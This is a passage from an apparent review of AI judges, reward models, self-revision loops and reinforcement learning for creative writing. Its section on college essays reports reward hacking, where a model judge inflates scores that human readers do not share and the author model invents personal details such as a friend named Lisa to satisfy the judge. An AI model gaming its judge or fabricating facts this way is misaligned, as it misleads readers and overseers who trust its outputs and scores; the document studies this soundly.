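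The editors' overall verdicts hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can look too low when one label is rare, but a measure designed to avoid this problem reached only 0.21 for the pair that agreed most. The contrast with their agreement on passages is probably smaller than it looks, because the overlap figures aren't corrected for chance and editors who mark a lot of text will often overlap by luck.

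The editors also named different faults. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.01 on problems of tone and only 0.18 on factual errors, even though facts can in principle be looked up. Even so, texts with more marked passages were more likely to get the overall label (correlation 0.63). A developer might therefore get more consistent information by asking editors to mark weak passages than by asking them for a verdict.

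### The highest score a judge can reach

Disagreement between readers limits how often any judge can match a single reader's choices. Suppose that for every pair of stories, 75% of readers prefer the same one. Two randomly chosen readers agree if both side with the majority or both side against it, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen reader only 75% of the time, even though it is always right about which story most readers prefer.

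More generally, if two readers agree at a rate *a*, the highest rate at which a judge can match one reader is

ceiling = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

| Two readers agree | Highest possible match with one reader |
|---|---|
| 58% | 70% |
| 62.5% | 75% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 85% |

Scheurer and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries, and two annotators agreed on 70% of a selection of them. A perfect judge of those summaries could therefore have matched one annotator about 82% of the time.

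The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge, and the true ceiling is lower if they aren't. Suppose that readers are unanimous about half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. They still side with the majority 75% of the time on average, but now two readers also agree 75% of the time. A perfect judge would match a reader's choice no more often than another reader does, because no judge can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs.

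*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a test outside fiction, in which experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, so no judge could have agreed with individual experts more than 70% of the time. A model judge agreed with them 68% of the time, which is apparently close to the best possible, although with only 50 expert judgements the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

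If readers share one underlying opinion and their errors are independent, a model's correlation with a reader can be at most the square root of the correlation between two readers. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated research ideas, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.59 with the experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Under those assumptions, a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would have reached at least 0.75. A model that matches people as well as they match one another is as good a judge as one more person, but there can still be plenty of room for improvement.

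### Careless readers and divided readers

The 25% of readers who side against the majority may have read carelessly, or they may have different tastes. Suppose three quarters of readers prefer the version of Margaret's story with her father in it, and the rest prefer the comedy. If the minority would change their minds on a second reading, the majority's choice is the best guess about what everyone prefers, and more votes make that choice clearer. If they really prefer comedy, a model that learns from the majority will write worse stories for them, however many votes it learns from. A single round of votes isn't enough to tell which is the case.

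In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They kept creative and everyday requests that didn't call for technical accuracy. Users had named a winner 78.8% of the time. But when two other people reread a sample of 50 comparisons, they found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

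The researchers then had GPT-4o suggest why someone might prefer each answer. The reasons for preferring winning and losing answers looked much alike, with some users wanting detail and others brevity. An algorithm that sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning did not separate winners from losers at all. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm could easily have grouped the reasons by subject instead.

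Existing reward models agreed with the users' choices between about 60% and 69% of the time. Jia and colleagues trained a small reward model that also received a statement of what the user wanted, and it picked the matching answer 97.27% of the time. With the same information, GPT-4.1 scored 91.96%. These scores exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4o wrote the statements after reading both answers, so the statements could reveal which one the user chose. Still, reward models may disagree with users partly because they lack information about what each user wants.

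### A benchmark without obvious errors

Many tests of reward models include answers with factual or grammatical mistakes, so a model can score well by spotting those mistakes, even if it can't otherwise tell which writing is better. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with serious errors.

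Trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3, with the top mark for real creativity and style. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The table shows how often three kinds of model chose the text the annotators preferred. Scalar reward models produce only a score, while generative ones also write out their reasoning.

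| | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% | 52.7% |
| Three generative reward models | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% | 64.6% |
| Fourteen language models as judges, without special training | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% | 53.9% |

The averages for scalar reward models and untrained judges are poor, since guessing would score 50%. They are close to the 54% accuracy of the hypothetical judge in the earlier arithmetic. But the averages combine good and bad models. The best scalar model scored 62.6% on the English pairs, and the best untrained judge, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7%. With 1,200 pairs, neither of these scores is plausibly due to luck.

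One of the four scalar models, AceMath-7B, was built to grade mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about reward models in general. Its English results also look wrong. They match those of the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, and both models average 46.8%. The project's web page lists the same average for both. Leaving out both models' English results would raise the scalar models' average only to 54.7%, so the error, if it is one, doesn't change the overall conclusion.

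The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues emphasise for generative reward models is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5%, no better than the best scalar model. On average, generative models scored about 12 points higher than scalar models, not the 29 that the researchers highlight.

The 81.8% would be remarkable if correct. If each annotator sided with the wider majority 75% of the time, a vote among three of them would do so about 84% of the time, so even a judge that always sided with the wider majority would score about 84%. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the benchmark left out pairs with similar scores. There is also a small reason to doubt the figure, since the other models' scores for English scripts fit a set of 23 pairs, but no number of correct answers out of 23 gives this model's 85.9%.

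The large swings between genres are also based on very few texts. Ying and colleagues report accuracies ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%, and both extremes come from Chinese poetry. The percentages for that genre are consistent with a set of only 11 pairs, so the two scores probably represent two and nine correct answers.

The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the difference. A model that favors long texts could therefore score higher.

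### A benchmark from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used judgements from a much larger group of readers. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better.

The researchers filtered the pairs because votes depend on more than quality. Every story needed at least 10 votes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The story with more votes had to be the one posted later, because an earlier story has more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

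| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Best scalar reward model trained on the pairs | 78% |
| Best generative reward model trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained to reason before its verdict | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without special training | 58% |

These scores show that readers' preferences in fiction are partly predictable. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict readers' choices more than three quarters of the time without being given a definition of a good story. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a judge that is right 78% of the time has a *J* of 0.56, compared with 0.08 for one that is right 54% of the time, so a writer should learn seven times as fast from the more accurate judge.

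But the model may have learned what Reddit users like. The researchers read 50 pairs, and the winners often had a twist or surprising humour. They also trained a much simpler model on 32 automatically discovered features of the stories, and it predicted 61.2% of the votes. Witty dialogue and a character's inner thoughts counted in a story's favour, while long explanations of an invented world counted against it.

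The researchers also tested the reward model on new readers. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowdworkers preferred its "best" story over its "worst" only 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result, because comparing the extremes of 64 stories should make the choice easier. The reward model was trained on stories by people, and what it learned may not carry over to stories by models, which differ from one another in other ways.

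Crowdworkers may also be poor judges. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared expert ratings of summaries with ratings by crowdworkers and by two open models. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did. On fluency, neither the models nor the crowdworkers agreed with the experts.

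### Learning from professional edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of paragraphs by language models. The writers had removed clichés, needless explanation and other faults. Each edit provides the text before and after the changes, much like a critique and its revision, except that a professional made the revision.

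The researchers also combined five sets of preferences into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. Most ordinary language models did little better than chance on it, while the trained reward model reached 74%. Some of the comparisons paired a professional's prose with a model's, so part of this score may come from recognising AI writing.

In a more direct test, the reward model chose among several revisions of a draft, and nine experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time. This rose to 72.2% when the reward model's scores indicated a large difference in quality. A reward model that learned from experts can therefore help select better prose without a test of correctness.

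The preferences it learned differ from Reddit's. Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model on the same five sets, and the model chose correctly only about 52% of the time overall. It scored 66.8% on a set of imitations of an author's style, but between 47% and 54% on the other four. So a reward model that predicts one group's preferences very well can be nearly useless for predicting another's.

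### Why the benchmarks disagree about reasoning

The best model on WritingPreferenceBench reasons before it decides, but on LitBench, training a model to reason lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. This difference is relevant to critique-based training because a judge's written reasoning is a critique.

WritingPreferenceBench provides little evidence that reasoning explains the differences in accuracy between models. Ying and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways besides whether they reasoned. Two of the generative reward models have 7 billion parameters and write out their reasoning, but their English scores are 25 points apart. Among the fourteen untrained judges, the researchers found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 48.1%.

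Fein and colleagues made a closer comparison by training similar models on the same pairs, with and without written reasoning. But the models trained with reasoning learned to imitate GPT-4.1, whose choices matched readers' votes only 70% of the time. One of these models matched the votes 72% of the time. The training may have taught them GPT-4.1's preferences instead of the readers'.

The labels may also favour different ways of judging. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench had eight hours of training and worked from written standards for each genre, so a model that applies similar standards is following their procedure. Reddit users vote for what they enjoyed, and readers can enjoy a story without explaining why. A model that starts by listing a story's merits may give too much weight to those that are easy to describe.

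Genre is a less convincing explanation. WritingPreferenceBench includes functional documents, for which a checklist should be more useful than for stories, but the best model scored higher on English fiction (89.6%) than on functional documents (79.3%). Length could matter more, because the preferred texts are longer on WritingPreferenceBench but not on LitBench, though neither study tested whether the reasoning models favour long texts.

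An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, suggests that the type of training is important. They trained the same model, Gemma 3 12B, in several ways and tested it on LitBench and on the part of Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark that comes from LMArena:

| Training | LitBench | LMArena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Imitate critiques written by people | 63.8% | 61.5% |
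| Reward correct verdicts | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Reward correct verdicts and good critiques | 69.6% | 65.2% |

A separate model scores each critique by listing the points that a good critique of the two outputs being compared should cover, then checking which of them the critique covers correctly. The scoring model learned to do this from 12,000 examples with human critiques. A critique earns extra reward for its score only if its verdict also matches the human preference. Training a model to imitate critiques lowered its accuracy on LitBench, as in Fein and colleagues' experiment, while rewarding good critiques raised it.

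The gain on LitBench is small, and a simpler method that trained directly on preferences came within 0.3 points of it. None of these models was close to the 78% reached by the specialised reward models, which were trained on far more of the Reddit pairs.

A correct verdict is also weak evidence that the critique is good, because a judge with two options can pick the right one by luck. When Li and colleagues left out the reward for good critiques, 25.8% of the model's correct verdicts came with critiques that largely missed the main arguments in a human critique of the same pair. With the reward, this fell to 17.1%. GPT-5.5 compared the model's critiques with the human ones, and the pairs were general chatbot answers, not fiction.

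### Judges from 2026

Most of the judges in the two creative-writing benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tried newer ones on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders, a precaution that Ying and colleagues don't describe. The table shows five of the eight judges:

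| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |

One of the older and smaller models scored best, so greater general ability does not seem to make a model a better judge of literary writing. With so few pairs, differences of a few points could be chance.

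Rubrics barely changed the eight judges' average accuracy, which was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. On a set of long research reports, however, rubrics raised the average from 54.8% to about 71%. We would expect this difference from Sibley's argument, since coverage and structure are easier to list than style or emotional force, although a better rubric might have helped more.

The last column suggests that a developer could get more accurate training data from some judges by keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is reversed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 58.4% of the time overall. When its verdict changed with the order, it was right once and wrong once, which counts as 50%, so it must have been right about 72% of the time on the remaining pairs. Training on those pairs alone would mean discarding more than half of the data. The same calculation gives GPT-5.2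 only about 55%, so this wouldn't work for every judge.

Motwani and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.2, to measure the quality of stories. It may judge their short stories better than it judged these texts, but its score here is a reason to rely more on their human readers, who also preferred the trained model.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' and people's ratings of the same human-written stories on several qualities. The ratings were only weakly related, and for surprise the rank correlation was 0.01. Models are trained on so much text that what surprises a person may be predictable to them. A model may also label a twist as surprising because it recognises the device.

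The wording of the question can also matter. In a pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), the judges did badly when asked which of two responses was more "creative". They passed the competence check when asked which was "better" instead. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guide to slop that their editors had used, and its agreement with them on which texts were slop was no better than chance. The editors barely agreed with one another on that label, so no judge could have matched them well, but GPT-5 also applied it much less often, to 8% of the texts compared with about a third for the editors.

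GPT-6 Astra's good result on research ideas suggests that newer judges may do better, and in *InsightPro* stronger judges agreed more with the experts. But even there, the experts and all the judges agreed least on whether an idea was sound. Research ideas are also easier to discuss using stated criteria than stories are, so the result may not apply to fiction.

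## Repeated revision under a model's own critiques

A judge with a slight bias toward stories with morals does little harm when it compares two stories once. If a model revises a story five times and uses that judge in every round, the bias can affect the text five times. Researchers can study this without training by having a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite a text. Because the weights never change, any improvement or damage comes from the revision loop. The results still matter for training because a developer can fine-tune a model on the revised texts, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI.

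### Large gains on open-ended tasks

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested an early version of this loop on seven tasks. A model wrote an output, gave itself specific feedback with a suggested change, and rewrote the output with all its earlier drafts and feedback in view. It stopped after at most four rounds. The table gives GPT-4's results on six of the tasks:

| Task | What the score measures | First draft | After revision |
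|---|---|---|---|
| Solve maths problems | Correct answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Make a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Use 20 to 30 given words in a sentence | Words covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Invent an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Reply in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |

The smallest gain was in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, and the largest was in conversation, where no procedure can determine which reply is best. If useful critiques depended on a checkable criterion, we would expect the reverse.

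But the conversation and maths scores measure different things. The two conversation figures add up to 100 for every model in the study, so they are the shares of comparisons won by the draft and by the revision. An equally good revision would have scored 50. A slightly better revision can win every comparison, while the maths score rises only when a wrong answer becomes right. GPT-4 also had only about seven points left to gain in maths.

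GPT-4 was also the judge in the conversation task, so it was choosing between its own draft and revision. The researchers also did blind comparisons of 150 examples from each of three tasks. In conversation, they preferred the revision 47.6% of the time and the draft 19.7%, and had no preference in the rest. The gain therefore didn't just reflect GPT-4's preferences, although the researchers had designed the feedback prompts and may have been looking for the qualities specified in them.

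Many of the drafts also had obvious faults. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply contains no information about table tennis, and the revision adds some. A model can detect this fault without an answer key. GPT-4 also gained 30 points on the task with the required words, which a script can check. In both tasks, the model could identify what was wrong.

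In mathematics, the model often couldn't find the errors in its own solutions. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not improve with its own feedback, but it rose from 64.1% to 68.9% when an outside signal identified the wrong answers.

More rounds of revision did not always help. In one example, the model's scores for its successive acronyms were 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. Madaan and colleagues kept the highest-scoring version, which works only if the model's scores are reliable.

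### College essays revised by their own judge

To find out whether rising marks reflect better writing, researchers have to ask readers about every version. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge, writing feedback and giving the essay marks out of ten, both overall and for four rubric items: style, depth, details and conventions (grammar and punctuation). Another copy of the same model acted as the author and rewrote the essay. Each essay went through five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, and five with GPT-4 in both roles.

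The researchers also varied whether the judge and the author could each see one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of revisions per model. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same series, so they couldn't reward a version for improving on the last one.

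With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers' scores levelled off and fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, although no training took place.

When the researchers had GPT-3.5 score each essay alone, without the earlier versions and feedback, its scores stayed close to the readers'. Taking part in the revision therefore seems to have distorted its scoring.

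For example, in one series from the study, a student describes leading a school choral speaking team and ends with a joke about finishing in the top three. The judge's critique was that the essay needed deeper reflection, so the author added two sentences about trust and leadership after the joke. These additions spoil the ending and repeat earlier points, but the judge raised the mark for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the text unchanged, but the judge lowered the mark for details from 9 to 7.

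GPT-4's scores were also higher than the readers' and overstated the improvement, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds too.

### Why grammar kept improving

Conventions was the only rubric item for which both GPT-3.5's scores and the readers' scores kept rising. For style, depth and details, readers either saw no improvement after the first round or thought the essays got worse in the last few rounds.

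Conventions is also the most checkable of the four items. Once an essay has no errors in grammar or punctuation, there is nothing left to correct, but more depth or detail can always be requested.

GPT-4's revisions of an essay about happiness are one example. The rubric gives top marks for details only to essays with vivid description and "metaphoric language", and the judge praised the essay's "elusive butterfly of happiness" in every round from the second onwards. An early version ends by saying that happiness is just a thought away. GPT-4 then added a butterfly waiting for capture, then a net to catch it in, and finally a symphony for the strings of our minds. By then, the judge was giving the essay 10 for style, 10 for depth and 9 for details, and still asking for more sensory description.

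The judge also asked for personal examples. The author had no information about the applicant's life, so it made some up. It added a lonely semester during "my college years", although the essay was for a college application, and later a cheerful best friend called Lisa who is a successful lawyer. The judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 10. Lisa's existence is a checkable fact, but the rubric had no criterion for it.

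The grammar result fits the argument that critiques need a checkable criterion, but it doesn't prove that checkability was the cause. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so replacing a student's sentences with a model's would raise the grammar score even if the critiques were useless. Pan and colleagues did not include revisions without critiques, which would have tested whether the critiques helped.

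Rewriting may also improve some items more than others. In *HLER* (2026), a model reviewed and revised economics papers, and its average score for them rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Its marks for clarity rose by 2.1 points, but those for novelty rose by only 0.3. Rewording can make a paper clearer, even though clarity isn't strictly checkable, but it can't make the paper's ideas more novel.

### When author and judge share a history

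The gap between GPT-3.5 and the human readers depended on what the two roles could see:

| | Author sees one earlier round | Author sees three |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge sees one earlier round** | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| **Judge sees three** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

The amount of history can't explain this pattern, because the mismatched pairs saw more of it in total than the pair that saw one round each. Pan and colleagues suggest that when both roles have the same history, they come to misread the rubric in the same way, and that the author then makes changes that look good only to a reader who misreads it the same way.

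A judge might also give a revision higher marks simply because it is a revision, but this doesn't explain why the gap disappeared in two of the four settings, since the judge could see earlier versions in all of them. However, each setting had only 23 essays, and a real gap can fail to reach statistical significance in such a small sample.

*MaRGen* (2025) tested for this expectation in market research reports. A model that compared versions of the same report without knowing their order still consistently preferred the later ones. The researchers looked through the reports and agreed. But the system's reviewer scored clarity and layout, where early drafts had a lot of room to improve.

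When a model scores a revision with its own previous critique in view, a higher score is weak evidence of better fiction, because the model may score a story higher for following its advice. The editor model in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) scored revisions this way. Its scores rose in every round, with the largest gain in the first.

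Newer models may still be affected by the earlier conversation when they look for errors in a text. *Cross-Context Review* planted 150 errors in programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combines the share of planted errors that the model found with the share of its complaints that were right. The model scored 28.6% when it reviewed a text in a fresh session. A single review in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1%, which is not significantly lower. The clearest harm came from a second review in that original session, which scored 21.7% because the model found fewer of the errors and made more false complaints than it had in the single review.

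Having written the draft in the same conversation seems to matter less when the model is judging one checkable change. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered models checker-verified fixes to their own drafts. The models decided in the same conversation where they had written the draft, but showed little or no preference for their own version. They rejected about 15% of the good fixes. In 38 of 39 rejections, the model objected that the fix was inadequate or broke something, so it was applying a stricter standard than the checker and not merely favoring its own words.

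### Whether the loop can stop

The essay study used models that are now several generations old, and it didn't train a model on the revisions. Its instructions also made it hard to leave a good essay alone, because the judge had to suggest improvements even if the essay was already well written, and the author had to make real edits instead of copying the text. A human editor given the same instructions might also make a good essay worse.

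A newer model with more freedom behaved differently. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. The model had to preserve every claim and number, and it rewrote the text without first writing a critique. At temperature zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average. After an average of 2.6 rounds, the abstracts reached a version that the model returned unchanged.

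A text that the model no longer changes is stable, but not necessarily good. Wu and colleagues had a Gemini model compare the original, the first revision and the last revision of ten of the abstracts. It chose the last revision every time and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. No people judged the abstracts, so the result could reflect a preference that the two models share. Abstracts also leave less room for invention than stories do, and nobody asked the model for more imagery.

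Other studies also find that most of the benefit comes early. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that repeated self-revision on a question-answering task stopped adding information after the first pass. *RealCritic* (2025) found that, averaged over eight tasks, several models gained less with each round of critique, while OpenAI's o1-mini kept its gains. Diminishing returns therefore occur outside prose too, but a developer with an answer key can see when to stop.

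In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how many rounds of critique and revision work best for fiction. Three copies of a small Llama model wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words, criticised one another's drafts and revised their own. GPT-4o's scores for most qualities peaked in the third round, while its scores for scientific ideas and logic rose slightly until the fourth and then fell. Nine students later gave the finished stories about 4 out of 5, close to GPT-4o's marks, but they didn't rate the drafts, so we can't tell from their scores whether the revisions improved the stories.

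### Revisions that readers preferred

Human readers have preferred texts after many rounds of revision. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) had three models suggest and make improvements to real documents, from business memos to creative writing. The models made five edits per round for ten rounds, and people compared the document with the original after each round. GPT-4o made small changes, and readers judged that its documents improved steadily. This result is better than the one for GPT-3.5's essays, and it came after twice as many rounds.

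Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its own suggestions more accurately than the other two models, but it inserted far more text and readers gave its documents lower ratings. Across the models, ratings tended to be lower when insertions were larger and higher when deletions were larger. Professional editors often suggested removing or replacing something, while the models mostly suggested additions. The models were also poor at predicting which of their own suggestions people would accept.

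Adding text is an easy way to answer a critique, since new sentences can address a complaint without anyone having to decide what to cut. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the median paper grew from 3,600 words to 4,300 over three submissions. When the writer changed a file connected to a rubric item with less than full marks, the score rose in 47% of cases and fell in 6%. A model gave the marks, so they don't show whether readers would have welcomed the extra 700 words. A word limit, which a script can enforce, would prevent this kind of growth.

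Professional writers also preferred revised text in the study of editing by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which used a single round. They fine-tuned models on professional edits to find weak phrases, rewrite them and put the new versions into the draft. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, the editing model produced 20 revisions. Their reward model discarded any that scored below the draft. The nine writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the one with the highest score:

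| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Most of the benefit came from selecting among the editing model's revisions. The highest-scoring revision improved on the draft's average rank by 0.68, compared with 0.17 for a random one, and even the random revision had passed the reward model's filter.

The same study suggests why later rounds are harder to judge. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied professional edits to a paragraph one at a time, each edit raised the reward model's median score by about 0.2 points. But when two versions differed by half a point or less, a professional writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the difference was more than three points. A reward model can therefore detect the combined effect of many good edits but still judge the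 next edit little better than chance.

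## Reinforcement learning on creative writing

A reward model that is little better than chance at judging single edits can still make a model's writing much better or worse, because reinforcement learning applies its judgements thousands of times and the effects stay in the weights. In training on fiction, the score may rise while the stories get no better, or the stories may improve for a while and then stop improving. They may also become more alike, even if each is good when read alone.

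Researchers can't detect these problems from the training score. To find out whether stories have improved, they need a judge that wasn't used in training. They also have to test the model at several points to see when it stops improving, and read many of its stories together to notice that it keeps writing much the same story.

### Turning critiques into better first drafts

In their work on RL from Text Feedback, Song and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, mathematics and stories, so we can use their results to compare tasks with and without an answer key. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. They aimed to improve the Llama model's first drafts, since users want a good answer before anyone has written a critique.

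A model that revised its work during ordinary GRPO training learned to use critiques, but on most tasks its first drafts were only about as good as those of a model trained without them. The researchers therefore developed two methods that use critiques to improve the first draft directly.

Self-distillation, like Critique-GRPO, has the model revise its drafts in response to critiques, then updates it as though it had written each revision from the prompt alone. A revision becomes more or less probable according to its advantage:

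advantage = score of the revision − average score of the first drafts

Suppose the first drafts of the library story average 5 out of 10 and every revision scores 8. GRPO normally compares the revisions with one another, so each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. If they are compared with the first drafts' average instead, each has an advantage of 3, and the model learns to write first drafts like the revisions.

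Self-distillation works well if the judge's scores are right. But if the judge gives every revision an undeserved extra point, the model learns to write whatever earned that point, whereas an algorithm that compares revisions with one another cancels the error out.

In feedback modelling, the model learns to predict the critique of its own draft while reinforcement learning continues. Training maximises

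reward + λ · log P(critique | prompt, draft)

where λ, set to 0.2, controls how much the prediction counts. This resembles Critique Fine-Tuning, except that the drafts are the model's own.

Song and colleagues' theory suggests that critiques help most when success is rare. With a right-or-wrong reward, a model that solves a share ε of its problems needs roughly 1/ε attempts to get useful information, whereas a critique also provides information about failed attempts. The untrained Llama model solved only about one in 17 of the logic puzzles. A judge can give every story a graded score, so this reason for using critiques applies less to fiction.

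### Gains on puzzles and on stories

The table shows scores for first drafts. In the Knights and Knaves puzzles, the task is to work out which characters are telling the truth. The column for a better prompt shows scores for Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights.

| Task | Untrained | Better prompt | GRPO without critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
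|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (share correct) | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| MATH500 (share correct) | 0.376 | 0.424 | 0.558 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench stories (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The best method closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model's LitBench score and a perfect 10, compared with 87% of the gap to a perfect score on the puzzles. By this measure, the model improved almost as much on stories as on puzzles, although a 10 is only the highest mark the judge can give a story, while a perfect puzzle score means every answer is right.

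The model that scored the LitBench stories may also have written the critiques used in training. Song and colleagues describe the judge only as a language model, but elsewhere they use "judge" to mean the feedback provider, which was Qwen3-235B. No people rated the stories, and the scores don't come from the Reddit votes that LitBench is known for.

WritingBench provides a more independent test. Its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, comes from a different company and uses a separate rubric for each task. The largest gain on WritingBench was 1.00 points, compared with 4.60 on LitBench. The tasks explain some of this difference, because the model was trained only on stories and WritingBench also includes financial, legal and academic documents. The model may also have learned preferences of the LitBench judge that GPT-4.1-mini doesn't share, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

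The results for the better prompt are another reason for caution. Changing the instructions, with only 20 training examples, produced 88% of the best gain on LitBench but no gain on the puzzles. Apparently, given suitable instructions, the untrained model could already write stories that the judge scored highly, but no instructions could make it solve the puzzles. Much of the LitBench gain may therefore come from learning what the judge scores highly rather than how to write better.

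Before training, revising a story in response to a critique raised its score from 4.20 to 5.84. After self-distillation, first drafts scored 8.80 and a critique added only 0.40, so the model had learned to make most of the changes a critique would have prompted in its first draft.

Self-distillation worked better for writing, while feedback modelling worked better for the puzzles and usually for mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute this to critiques being easier to predict in mathematics and reasoning. They describe the feedback on those tasks as "more subjective", but presumably mean the opposite. A critic can point to the specific error in a faulty calculation, but could reasonably make many different comments on a story.

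The researchers also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing them with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then worked less well on both the puzzles and MATH500. They didn't run this test on stories. Researchers could run a comparable test by giving the model only its score, which would show whether the critic's advice improves fiction or a second attempt is enough.

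### Comparing stories one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model without using a stronger model as the critic. In their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, the judge is a frozen copy of the same model, usually a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares each pair on one criterion, such as whether the plot makes sense. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven stories it beats.

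Training starts with a single criterion, how well the story follows the prompt. The method adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. At step 450, for example, "show, don't tell" counts for a half, while following the prompt, plot, character and tension count for an eighth each. A story that beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion, and half of them on average on the older ones, gets a reward of

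½ × 6/7 + ½ × ½ ≈ 0.68

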